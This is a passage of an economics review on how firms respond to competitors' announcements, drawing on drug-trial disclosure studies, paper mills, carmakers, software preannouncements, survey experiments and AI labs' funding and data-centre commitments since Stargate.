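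Zhang's finding is the most direct evidence that the same kind of announcement can deter or encourage competitors, depending on who makes it. It fits the idea of a contestable lead, since a weak rival's lead is easier to close. But a firm that cuts investment in one therapeutic area may move the money to another where its rivals are weaker. Starting a trial is also expensive, so the result may not apply when a rival merely announces a plan.

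Firms can also respond to announcements that contain little useful information. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023) describes a study of 9,041 projects at the world's 15 largest drug companies between 1999 and 2016. Companies were more likely to move a drug into trials when they saw rivals' projects in phases I and II, but the drugs they chose for this reason were no more likely to win approval. A drug's chances improved only when a rival had succeeded in phase II with a drug for the same condition, not just one in the same therapeutic area.

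The researchers concluded that executives should give rivals' early trials little or no weight. In the executives' defence, a rival's trial might reveal how much a treatment could sell for, which approval rates don't measure.

These companies moved towards their rivals' early trials, while the firms in Zhang's study moved away from strong rivals. The studies measured different decisions, one about a single drug and the other about investment across a therapeutic area. All 15 companies were also large, and Zhang found that a firm's strength affects its response.

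### Learning from a rival's failure

When a rival's drug fails, a firm has one competitor fewer but also a reason to doubt its own drug, if the two work in the same way. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used this to measure the effects of competition and learning separately. The data covered 10,639 phase II projects from 1997 to 2014, each a drug aimed at a particular disease. Krieger compared projects whose rivals had just failed with projects of the same age and for the same disease whose rivals hadn't. He counted two drugs as using the same technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way.

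| The rival's failed drug | What the failure suggests | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own project over the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | Less competition, but doubtful science | Up 109% |
| Different disease, same technology | Doubtful science | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different technology | Less competition | No clear change |

When Krieger pooled all the failures, firms appeared not to react. By far the most common failures were of drugs that targeted the same disease with a different technology, and these hid the strong responses to the others. A study of AI labs that averaged over all announcements might find no reaction for the same reason.

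The largest effect, a 109% increase in the rate at which firms drop projects, is small in absolute terms because firms dropped only about 1.2% of projects in a typical quarter. At the higher rate, a firm would drop about 5% of its projects over six months instead of 2.4%. Krieger estimates that without this learning, firms would have run phase II trials for 3.7% longer in total. The learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

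In 2018, the biotechnology company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a trial of a similar drug and cited epacodastat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, even if neither firm learned from the other. Krieger found no increase in dropped projects during the nine months before a rival announced its failure, which makes this explanation less likely. That finding doesn't rule it out entirely, because trials that started together may also produce results together.

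When few firms were working on a disease, a firm was more likely to continue developing its own drug after a rival's drug failed, as long as the rival's drug used a different technology. Losing one of two rivals raises a firm's expected sales much more than losing one of twenty.

Firms also responded less to rivals' results once they had good evidence of their own. Krieger found no response to a rival's phase II failure among 3,195 phase III projects. Among phase II projects, a rival's failure in a different disease raised the drop rate by about 88% if the firm had few rivals using the same technology, but only by about 16% if it had many. A firm with many such rivals can expect more results soon, so it has less reason to act on any single result.

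### What rivals' successes do

If failures discourage firms that use the same technology, successes should encourage them. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues measured both effects in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*. The table shows the change in a firm's probability of starting a phase II trial when the number of rival trials with a given result rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that number typically varies.

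| Rivals' phase II results | Drugs with a similar mechanism | Competing drugs in the same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | Up 1.65 percentage points | Down 1.08 points |
| More failures | Down 1.17 points | Up 1.86 points |

When a rival succeeds with a drug that has a similar mechanism, the result mostly shows that the approach is feasible, and firms respond by starting more trials. They start fewer when a competing drug in the same class succeeds, which mostly means a smaller market. Both responses are large enough to measure, so a rival's success has no single effect on drug companies.

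### When disclosure becomes compulsory

Firms choose what to announce, so a study of voluntary announcements may partly measure what firms thought was safe to reveal. Two changes in US rules reduce this problem because they forced firms to publish results they might have preferred to hide.

A 2007 law required companies to publish the detailed design and results of many trials, whether or not the drug worked. Before that, rivals often knew only that a trial had started or stopped. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, examined 24,608 yearly records of company projects from 2002 to 2012. After the law, firms became about 5% more likely to suspend a project, and they started fewer new ones.

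The law took effect shortly before the financial crisis, so simply comparing the years before and after it could be misleading. Hsu and colleagues therefore compared diseases that the law affected to different degrees. Medical journals had announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in a public database, so academics, who need to publish, had a reason to register theirs. By 2007, firms already knew a lot about others' work on diseases where universities ran many of the trials, and the law added little. Suspensions rose more for diseases where companies ran most of the trials.

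The law also reversed how firms responded to each other's suspensions. Before 2007, a firm was less likely to suspend a project when its peers suspended theirs, as it would be if it cared mainly about having fewer competitors. After 2007, when firms could see why their peers had stopped, it was more likely to, especially if the published details showed that a peer's drug had failed. Firms short of money reacted more strongly, probably because they could least afford to repeat a peer's mistake.

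Disclosure reduced investment here partly because most drugs fail. Hsu and colleagues cite a failure rate of 96%, so most of what firms learned was discouraging. The same amount of learning could raise investment in a field where most published results are successes.

In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened the reporting rules for drug trials. Cunningham and colleagues compared trials before and after the change.

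| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II trials with results published within two years of completion | 68% | 78% |
| The same, for unsuccessful trials | 60% | 75% |
| The same, for successful trials | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a phase II trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase I trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |
| Average number of sites in a cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

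Firms published more and moved more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think that firms were waiting to learn from each other. Suppose a trial costs Birch 50, and this kind of drug has a 60% chance of working. Success is worth 100 if Birch starts now and 90 if it starts a year later, because its patent will have less time to run. Starting now is worth 10 on average. If Birch waits and Alder publishes the result of an equivalent trial, Birch invests only if Alder succeeded, so waiting is worth 60% of 40 (90 minus 50), or 24. If Alder publishes nothing, Birch has lost a year and its trial is worth only 4.

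Birch should therefore wait if the chance that Alder publishes is above 30% and start now if it is below. A rule that raises the chance from 20% to 80% makes waiting better, even though Birch has learned nothing discouraging. Alder can reason the same way, and if both firms wait, neither can learn from the other.

The figures in the table could have another cause, such as rising trial costs. Stronger evidence is that firms were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished without reporting results, but only from 2017 onwards, when firms had more reason to expect those results to become public. Rising costs alone would not easily explain this pattern.

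A firm that waits like this slows down because it expects new information, and it may speed up again as soon as that information arrives, so an observer who stopped watching after a year would mistake the delay for deterrence.

Publishing failures can speed up a race. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) models a winner-takes-all race and finds that firms invest earlier when failures are public. Suppose Birch has tested an idea without finding a fault and thinks it 60% likely to be good. If the idea were bad, there is a 50% chance that its rival Alder would have found a fault by now. When firms publish their failures, Alder's silence raises Birch's estimate to 75%. When they don't, Alder may have quietly given up, so Birch learns nothing from its silence and stays at 60%. If investing costs 70 and winning is worth 100, Birch invests now when failures are published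 and looks for more evidence when they aren't.

The two theories differ on whether firms must pay for evidence. In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, both firms receive information for free while they wait, and only the final investment is expensive. In drug development, the evidence comes from expensive trials, so each firm would like the other to pay for it. Drug companies can also often profit from coming second. A firm that would earn nothing from second place would have to weigh what it could learn for free by waiting against the risk of losing the whole prize.

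### Firms that go quiet

Rivals can also respond to news by revealing less. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) found that a firm became 13% less likely to report its trial results after the FDA approved a competitor's drug. Nobody can predict exactly when the FDA will approve a drug, so the approvals probably didn't coincide with other changes in the firms' plans.

An earlier version of Kao's study, *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (2022), gives more detail and covers trials that began between 2007 and 2019. Firms in competitive markets reported results less often and later. They also became less likely to design trials that would produce information useful to rivals. Companies responded to competition more than publicly funded researchers did, which suggests that profit was part of the reason. Reporting fell for both good and bad projects,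 so the firms weren't simply hiding failures. Kao estimates that firms would have reported the results of another 1,374 trials without the effect of competition.

Rivals' published results have a similar effect. Capkun, Lou and colleagues found in *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?* that a firm was less likely to publish its own trial results when its peers had published results from more closely related trials. HEC Paris, the business school where one of the researchers works, suggests that a firm that drops a drug after reading its peers' results may not take the time to report on the abandoned project, so the motive may not be secrecy.

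In Kocourek's model of a race with two breakthroughs, firms also kept quiet once a competitor had revealed its progress. This makes responses harder to measure, because a researcher who judges a firm's effort by its publications might conclude that a rival's success made the firm give up, when the firm had only stopped talking about its work.

### Announcing, publishing and patents

A patent application usually stays secret for 18 months, but the firm can announce it earlier without revealing how the invention works. In the model in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, a follower who hears of a pending patent learns that the leader has succeeded, which makes it more optimistic about its own research, but it must also consider the cost of infringing the leader's patent. If the two firms' projects are very similar, the optimism outweighs the concern about infringement and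 the follower invests, so the leader stays silent. If they are less similar, the announcement deters the follower because the concern about infringement is stronger.

David Angenendt and Bernhard Ganglmair tested their model on press releases in which US firms announced patent applications. Firms announced more often in industries where their research was less similar. They also announced more often where a firm tends to produce less when its rival produces more, since news of the leader's strength then makes the follower cut back. Both patterns fit the model. They are evidence of when firms choose to announce, and so of how they expect rivals to react, but they don't show whether rivals actually invested less.

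A firm that is behind in a patent race can delay the leader by publishing its findings. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious given what is already public, so publication can raise the standard that the leader's invention must meet. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) and *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) both describe this strategy.

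Suppose a patent requires ten steps of progress. Alder has taken eight and Birch five, and each new step is equally likely to come from either firm. Birch has an 11% chance of finishing first. If Birch publishes its five steps and the patent office then requires twelve steps, Alder needs four more and Birch seven, and Birch's chance rises to 17%. Alder learns little from the publication because it was already ahead. Publishing helps Birch by lengthening the race, not by making Birch look strong or changing Alder's wish to win. Because the race is longer, both firms will probably spend more before it ends.

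Older studies looked at whether firms race at all. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?* (from the mid-1990s), used internal records from large drug companies and found only a weak link between one company's research spending and its rivals', after accounting for scientific opportunities visible to all of them. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that among makers of computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s, firms behind the leader were the most likely to improve their products. This is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers' model predicts, possibly because the leader's new drives would mostly have replaced sales of its own old ones. Neither study isolated the effect of an announcement, but both give reason not to assume that firms in an apparent race are responding mainly to each other.

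### How far the comparison with AI holds

The leading AI labs resemble the closest competitors in Krieger's study, because they sell to many of the same customers and train similar models on similar chips. Drug firms that shared both a market and a technology reacted most strongly to each other, and they reacted more to the scientific news than to the change in competition. If labs do the same, one lab's success with a new method should lead others to invest more in it. But a rival's success may also discourage labs more than it would for a typical drug, because there are few leading labs, and drug firms cared more about losing a competitor when they had few.

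Drug firms learned most clearly from each other's failures, which disclosure rules make public. AI labs have no similar duty to publish when, for example, a training method fails after months of work. They mostly hear of their rivals' successes, so what they learn from each other is probably more encouraging than what drug firms learn. They may also unknowingly repeat each other's failures.

Drug trials also have stages that mean the same thing for every company. A firm with a drug in phase III knows it is ahead of a rival in phase II, and roughly how likely each drug is to succeed. About 32% of phase II projects reach phase III and 16% win approval, according to figures Krieger cites. An AI lab that reads a competitor's test scores has no such scale for judging whether it can still catch up. Rival labs may therefore guess differently and respond to the same announcement in opposite ways.

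Patents affect both what the winner gains and what a company loses by waiting. A drug company that wins a patent can block close copies for years, so its rivals have good reason to give up. AI labs can often match a competitor's model by other means and sell to the same customers, so an announcement is less likely to drive them out. A drug company also loses money by waiting because its patent will expire. Labs have no such deadline, but a lab that waits may lose customers, and its methods go out of date quickly. It is unclear whether drug companies or labs lose more by waiting, and this determines whether labs would respond to disclosure by waiting, as drug firms did after 2017.

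Drug development and AI also differ in speed. The drug firms Krieger studied made most of their response to their closest rivals' failures within six months, which is fast for projects that last for years. In AI, a rival can release a new model in that time. Quarterly records would combine the responses to several announcements.

Once a company has an approved drug for a disease, a rival can drop its own project for good if a second drug isn't worth developing. AI labs develop one model after another, so a lab that cancels a model because a competitor's is better will probably move its researchers and chips to the next one. The AI equivalent of a dropped drug may therefore be a change in research direction with no fall in spending.

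The features that make drug studies convincing are mostly missing from AI. Demand for treatments changes slowly, and the discovery behind a drug is usually years old by the time the drug reaches trials. A common cause is therefore unlikely when two drug firms change course within months of each other. Common causes are much more likely among AI labs, so researchers who applied Krieger's method to labs' spending could mistake a reaction to cheaper chips for a strong response to rivals' announcements.

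## Evidence from announced factories, unreleased software and experiments

A data centre is more like a paper mill than a drug trial. Companies announce data centres and paper mills long before they open, can often still cancel them, and sell the output to customers their competitors also want. Economists have studied which announced mills companies finished, and whether a rival's announcement made a company drop its own.

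### Paper mills that never opened

Christensen and Caves (1997), in *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, studied announced capacity expansions in eleven North American pulp and paper industries. They asked which projects companies later abandoned, and whether this depended on projects that rivals unexpectedly announced in the following year. They compare the process to a continual auction, in which each announcement is a bid for a place in the market and some companies withdraw when too many bid.

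Their supplementary results give the effects as changes in the odds that a company abandons a project. The table applies these estimates to an imaginary project that would otherwise have a 20% chance of being abandoned.

| What is different about the project | Chance that the company abandons it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Rivals unexpectedly announce one more project | 24% |
| Rivals unexpectedly announce one more project in the same region | 29% |
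| The company gave no date for it | 88% |

Rivals' announcements made companies give up projects, but a company's own announcement was a much better guide to what it would do. Companies probably left out a date because they hadn't made firm plans, so the missing date itself probably didn't cause them to give up. Small companies announced a disproportionate number of the projects. They were also more likely than large companies to abandon them, partly because they more often planned to build on a new site, which is riskier than adding a machine to an existing mill.

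Christensen and Caves also tested whether companies with a record of finishing their announced projects were more likely to finish the next one, as they might be if they wanted to protect their reputation. They measured reputation in six ways and found no clear effect with any of them. However, they had no information about the companies' records before 1977, so they may have missed an effect.

The average effect of rivals' announcements combines two opposite responses. An unexpected announcement made rivals more likely to abandon their projects in less concentrated industries, where many companies shared the market, but more likely to finish them in concentrated industries, where a few companies had most of it.

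One possible explanation is that a company with few rivals has more to gain from showing that it won't back down. Suppose Birch announces a mill and then Alder announces one too. Birch will now lose 5 if it finishes its mill. If it gives up, rivals will expect it to give up again, and they will build mills that take sales worth 8 from the companies already in the market. If Birch is the only such company, it loses all 8, so it does better to finish. If it is one of twenty equal companies, its share of the loss is only 0.4, so it does better to give up. Christensen and Caves' results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

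Another explanation is that companies in concentrated industries pay more attention to what an announcement implies about demand. If a large, well-informed rival plans a mill, demand for paper may be about to rise. Christensen and Caves accounted for growth in demand and the share of capacity in use, but companies may have had information that these figures missed. Good news about demand would lead companies both to announce new projects and to finish old ones, so it could make announcements appear to encourage rivals in the concentrated industries. It can't explain the opposite result in the less concentrated ones, where the true deterrent effect may be larger than the estimate.

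Only a few companies can afford to build the largest AI data centres, so the concentrated industries are the closer comparison. They suggest that one large lab's announcement is unlikely to make another cancel a data centre, and might make the other lab more determined to finish it. An announcement might still deter the many smaller companies that rent out chips. The comparison is limited because demand for paper never grew as fast as demand for AI. The study also covers only announced projects, so it misses any company that a rival's news deterred before it announced one.

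### When a rival's plan is good news

Carmakers' production plans can help separate news about demand from news about a rival. For decades, US carmakers told a trade journal how many cars they planned to build, up to six months ahead, and then revised the figures as the production month approached. Doyle and Snyder's *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry* (1999) compares these plans with actual production from 1965 to 1995. The industry was concentrated, with General Motors holding about 42% of the market on average, Ford 21% and Chrysler 11%.

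Carmakers could freely revise their announced production plans, but when one announced a large plan or raised an earlier one, its rivals still tended to raise their own plans and build more cars. Ford and General Motors responded to each other, as did Ford and Chrysler, but General Motors and Chrysler did not.

When a carmaker planned to build fewer cars, its rivals cut production too. But when a strike cut a carmaker's production for reasons unrelated to demand, its rivals built more cars than they had planned. Doyle and Snyder concluded that carmakers learned about overall demand for cars from their rivals' plans.

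The best response to a rival's plan can depend on the reason for it. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, make the same product, which costs nothing to produce, and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. Each does best to sell 40 units if the other also sells 40. Alder then announces that it will sell 50. If Birch thinks Alder has found a cheaper way to reach customers, it should cut its own sales to 35, because Alder's extra units will lower the price. If Birch thinks Alder has seen demand rise, so that the price will be 150 minus total sales, it should raise its sales to 50.

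When a lab orders more chips, rivals that share many of its customers have good reason to suspect that demand for their own products is rising too, and would then order more chips themselves.

### Tests of capacity as a deterrent

*Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) tested the theory that established firms build spare capacity to keep newcomers out. Across 38 chemical products, it found that they rarely did, and that newcomers and established firms generally invested in similar ways. There were exceptions in other industries. *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (Lieberman, 2000) describes Dow Chemical, which had a near-monopoly on magnesium in the United States for much of the twentieth century, as trying to deter entry.

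Gilbert and Lieberman (1987), in *Investment and Coordination in Oligopolistic Industries*, studied 24 chemical products and found that when one firm built capacity, its rivals became less likely to expand, but only for a time. Suppose demand grows by one plant a year. If Alder builds this year's plant, Birch waits and builds next year's, so Alder has delayed Birch but gained no lasting advantage. Gilbert and Lieberman see this kind of preemption as a form of coordination, because firms take turns and avoid building too much at once. Large firms tended to maintain their market shares, while smaller ones tended to invest at the same time as their rivals, which makes overbuilding more likely.

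Established firms also responded differently to newcomers than to each other. According to Lieberman's (1987) study of 39 products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer arrived, but invested less when another established firm expanded, to make room for it. Firms in less concentrated industries made no such distinction.

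Chemical firms waited when rivals were actually adding capacity, whereas paper companies in concentrated markets were more likely to finish a project after a rival announced one. The reason may be that the paper companies were responding to plans that rivals could still cancel. A firm can't undo a rival's finished plant, so it may as well wait, but it might persuade a rival to cancel a plan by pressing ahead with its own. This is only a possible explanation, since the industries differ in other ways too, but it fits the theory that a binding contract deters a rival while a loose plan only gives it a date to beat.

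*Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* examines how established American casinos responded to plans for a new casino nearby. They expanded their floor space only when it was uncertain whether the new casino would open. If they had simply expected more visitors to the area, they would probably have expanded even when the opening was certain. The average expansion, 2,300 square feet, was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the planned casino would fail to open.

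The newcomer's plan led established casinos to spend more, and that spending appears to have helped keep the newcomer out. Some of the 6.8 points could have another cause, since casinos may have expanded most where they thought the newcomer was weak. The study also found that expansion deters newcomers best when they face other serious obstacles. An AI start-up that announces a large model before securing money and chips may be in a similar position, because the announcement gives established labs time to respond while the start-up can still fail.

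### Software announced before it exists

Software companies often announce products long before customers can buy them, a practice known as preannouncement. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) examined 123 software products from 1985 to 1995 and found that about 47% came out more than three months late. Critics call products that arrive very late or never "vaporware", and suspect that companies sometimes announce such products to scare off competitors.

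A competitor can infer something about a company's costs from its launch date, because an efficient developer spends less to meet an early date. Suppose Alder gains 15 if it convinces Birch that it is efficient, because Birch then stays out of the market. An efficient Alder can finish its product in six months. An inefficient Alder needs a year, or must spend an extra 20 to finish in six months.

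If nobody punishes a missed date, an inefficient Alder will also promise the product in six months and then deliver it late. Birch knows this, so it ignores the date. A penalty of 5 for being late wouldn't change this, because bluffing would still be worth 10 to Alder if Birch believed the date. A penalty above 15 makes the bluff unprofitable, and only an efficient Alder will then promise an early date.

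The penalty can also be too large. Even honest companies miss dates. If an efficient Alder has a 47% chance of being late, a penalty of 32 or more would cost it over 15 on average, so it too would refuse to name an early date. In this example, the date is informative only if the penalty is between 15 and about 32. A lab working on a new kind of model is probably even less able than a software company to predict when it will finish, which narrows the range further.

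The penalty for missing an announced launch date can be large. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed theirs and found that announcing the delay lowered a company's market value by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million. This overstates the penalty for bluffing, because the share price fell partly on the product's lower expected earnings, which would have reduced the company's value even if it had admitted the later date from the start.

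Customers and rivals also find it hard to tell a bluff from bad luck. If one company in ten bluffs and is always late, and the rest are late 47% of the time, only about 19% of late products come from bluffers. If customers therefore forgive most delays, companies risk less by bluffing. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010, *Vaporware*) modelled a company that cares about its reputation and makes free announcements about a future product. They found that such announcements can reveal part of what the company knows about the product's quality.

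An announcement can also attract competitors if nobody knows whether a new kind of product will sell. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyzes an established company that has a private estimate of the market and faces a possible rival. The company might announce a product it doesn't intend to develop to deter the rival. But an announcement also suggests that the company expects the product to sell. If that is news to the rival, the company may do better to launch without warning.

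Investors seem to distinguish between serious preannouncements and bluffs. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) is an event study of how share prices moved around the dates of preannouncements. Prices rose after preannouncements that included evidence and would be hard to reverse, but didn't respond to ones that companies could easily go back on.

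Much less is known about how rival software companies responded. Counts of late products and movements in share prices can't show whether a competitor cancelled a project or hurried one. Competitors could also be less sceptical than investors, because a competitor that ignores a true announcement might lose its market, while an investor who believes a bluff loses a little money.

### Telling companies what their competitors do

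The ideal test would give news about competitors to some companies and withhold it from others at random, so that the second group shows what companies do without it. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run in the 2025 edition of the Bank of Italy's survey of companies with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 companies answered the relevant questions.

Each company first estimated what share of similar companies used robots or AI. The researchers then told a random half of the companies the actual share for their size and sector, calculated from the previous year's survey. Finally, all the companies said what share of competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to use them themselves.

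Before receiving information, 93% of companies underestimated their competitors. The average underestimate across all companies was about 25 percentage points. The table shows what changed after they received the information.

| | Without the information | With the information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors using robots or AI by 2027 | 19.3% | 27.4% | 8.1 points |
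| Companies planning to use robots | 37.6% | 44.3% | 6.7 points |
| Companies planning to use AI for prediction | 48.1% | 50.2% | 2.1 points (not significant) |
| Companies planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The companies responded to their competitors by planning to use more robots, but not clearly more AI. The estimates for AI are too imprecise to rule out effects as large as 7 points for predictive AI or 5 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies may care less about competitors' use of AI because many of those competitors are only experimenting with it. Companies that had underestimated their competitors the most raised their plans for robots by 11.2 points, compared with 3.4 points for the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

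Most companies in the survey could go back and change their first estimate after seeing the correct figure, and some apparently did. The researchers dealt with this by predicting each company's original estimate from the answers of companies that received no information. A more basic limitation is that the survey recorded plans to buy robots, which companies may not carry out.

A larger European survey did find an effect on planned AI investment. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders*, ran a similar experiment with 3,316 companies in twelve EU countries at the end of 2025. Companies that learned how many similar companies had invested in AI planned to devote 10.13% of their investment to it over the following year, about a fifth more than the 8.33% planned by companies that weren't given this information.

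Nearly all of the effect came from news about companies in the same country. When a company expected one more percentage point of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Expecting more investment in Germany, France and Italy had no clear effect. Companies in other countries may be less direct competitors, or their experience may be a worse guide to whether AI will be useful at home. Baumann and colleagues found that the domestic effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition partly explains the effect.

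This is the reverse of what happened in the paper industry, where rivals' announcements encouraged companies in concentrated markets and discouraged them elsewhere. The difference probably arises because a rival's new mill adds to the supply of paper and leaves less room for another. A rival's new robot shows that robots are useful and threatens to lower the rival's costs, and a company can respond by buying a robot too. A lab's announcement of a new data centre is like the mill, because it adds to the supply of computing, while an announcement of a new training method is more like the robot.

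Both experiments used companies that buy AI and robots, most of them much smaller than the leading labs. The news also came from a central bank, which had no reason to mislead anyone. Rivals would probably give less weight to a lab's announcements about its own progress, because the lab has a reason to mislead them. Even when the figures came from the Bank of Italy, companies moved only about a quarter of the way from their own estimate to the official one.

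### A race between strangers

It is hard to tell from companies' plans whether they would take more risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

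A player who won or tied the race could also suffer a setback and lose all earnings from it. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The prize made safe development hard to sustain. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose safe development, each earns 1 a round plus half the prize, a total of 59. If one player chooses unsafe development once, that player has a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average payoff of about 99. The other player gets 8.6.

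The experiment didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices players made after the first round.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing unsafe development in the next round by 83% to 90%. This would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%.

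The result in the title is weaker. If both players had just chosen safe development, being one step behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a third, which would move an even chance to about 57%. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimate was instead that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

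The rules also gave players who were behind an extra reason to take risks. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose risked nothing by choosing unsafe development. A lab that rushes out a flawed model can lose customers or face lawsuits even if it never catches up, so it has more reason to be cautious than the players did.

Each player could always see the other's choices, risk and position, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival's known progress. It can't show how much this information mattered, because no pair played without it. Players also couldn't bluff or hide their progress, whereas a lab can do both when it decides what to announce.

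## AI funding rounds and computing commitments since 2025

No experiment has randomly chosen which AI labs are told what their competitors are doing. The best substitute is a dated record of what each lab announced, what it then had to pay, and what its rivals did next.

### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX launched Stargate, a company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI put the planned investment at $500 billion over four years and promised to start investing $100 billion immediately.

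Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote within hours that the partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Musk was wrong. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025), who analyse data centres at the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought both men were partly right, because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money but builders were already at work on the first site, in Texas. S&P Global (2025) noted that the first $100 billion reportedly included projects the partners had already announced. A rival who took the headline as $500 billion of new money was therefore badly misled, since on Musk's figure SoftBank had secured less than 2% of that amount.

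Microsoft and Meta also announced large spending plans in January 2025. Asked about Musk's claim, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied, "I'm good for my $80B", as Sherwood News reported. Microsoft had published that plan on January 3, before Stargate was announced. On January 24, Meta announced that it would spend $60–65 billion in 2025, up from about $39 billion in 2024. Stargate might have affected the date of Meta's announcement, but Meta is unlikely to have planned an increase of about 60% in the three days since Stargate was announced. It had told investors the previous October to expect significant growth, and it was due to publish its results on January 29.

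Musk's doubts about SoftBank's financing of Stargate held up, but a rival who dismissed the project as empty talk would have underestimated how much computing OpenAI would have. By July 2025 Musk was repeating those doubts, while OpenAI had reportedly secured a $30 billion deal with Oracle, according to Benzinga. A year later, OpenAI was building more data centres of its own, partly because Stargate was going badly, as 东方财富网's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026) reported. But OpenAI got its machines in Texas and signed for many more elsewhere.

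### Government funding after Stargate

France, the European Union and China all announced large AI investments within weeks of the Stargate announcement. The table separates the parts they had probably settled beforehand from the parts Stargate could have influenced.

| Announcement | Settled before Stargate | What Stargate could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| China's national AI fund, 60 billion yuan (January 17, 2025) | All of it, since it came four days earlier | Nothing |
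| Bank of China, 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years (late January) | Probably most of it | The date |
| France, €109 billion of mostly private investment (February 9) | The summit at which France presented it, and probably many of the deals | The decision to add the deals into one total |
| EU InvestAI, €200 billion (February 11) | A network of smaller "AI factories", with seven sites chosen in December 2024 | The total, and €20 billion for much larger sites |
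| China's venture fund, about 1 trillion yuan (March 6) | Unclear | Probably little, because the fund runs for twenty years and also covers fields such as quantum technology |

The French case has the clearest link to Stargate. President Macron called the €109 billion France's equivalent of what the United States had announced with Stargate. But France had agreed in November 2023 to host the summit, and more than half of the sum came from two investors, the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield, whose deals would normally take months to negotiate. Macron was responding to Stargate in how he presented the money, but it is much less clear whether investors would have committed less without it.

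Similarly, private companies had pledged €150 billion of the EU's €200 billion total through a separate initiative, so public money made up a quarter of it.

China's response to Stargate is the hardest to interpret because DeepSeek had released R1 the day before the announcement. In late February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, which could have been a reply to OpenAI, an attempt to keep up with DeepSeek or a bet on the demand that R1 had revealed.

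### Larger rounds for smaller stakes

The labs raised far more after Stargate than before. The table lists the largest rounds and the share of the company that new investors would own if all the money bought new shares at the announced price. The 2025 and February 2026 figures for Anthropic come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and the two for spring 2026 come from Your AI Reference (2026), a news site.

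| Date | Lab | Amount raised | Valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | About $230 billion | 8.7% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
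| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% |

In May 2026 Anthropic raised five times as much as it had in September 2025, while selling a slightly smaller share of the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's funding rounds each kept growing until the middle of 2026. If one lab's fundraising had deterred its rivals, they should have raised less or stopped.

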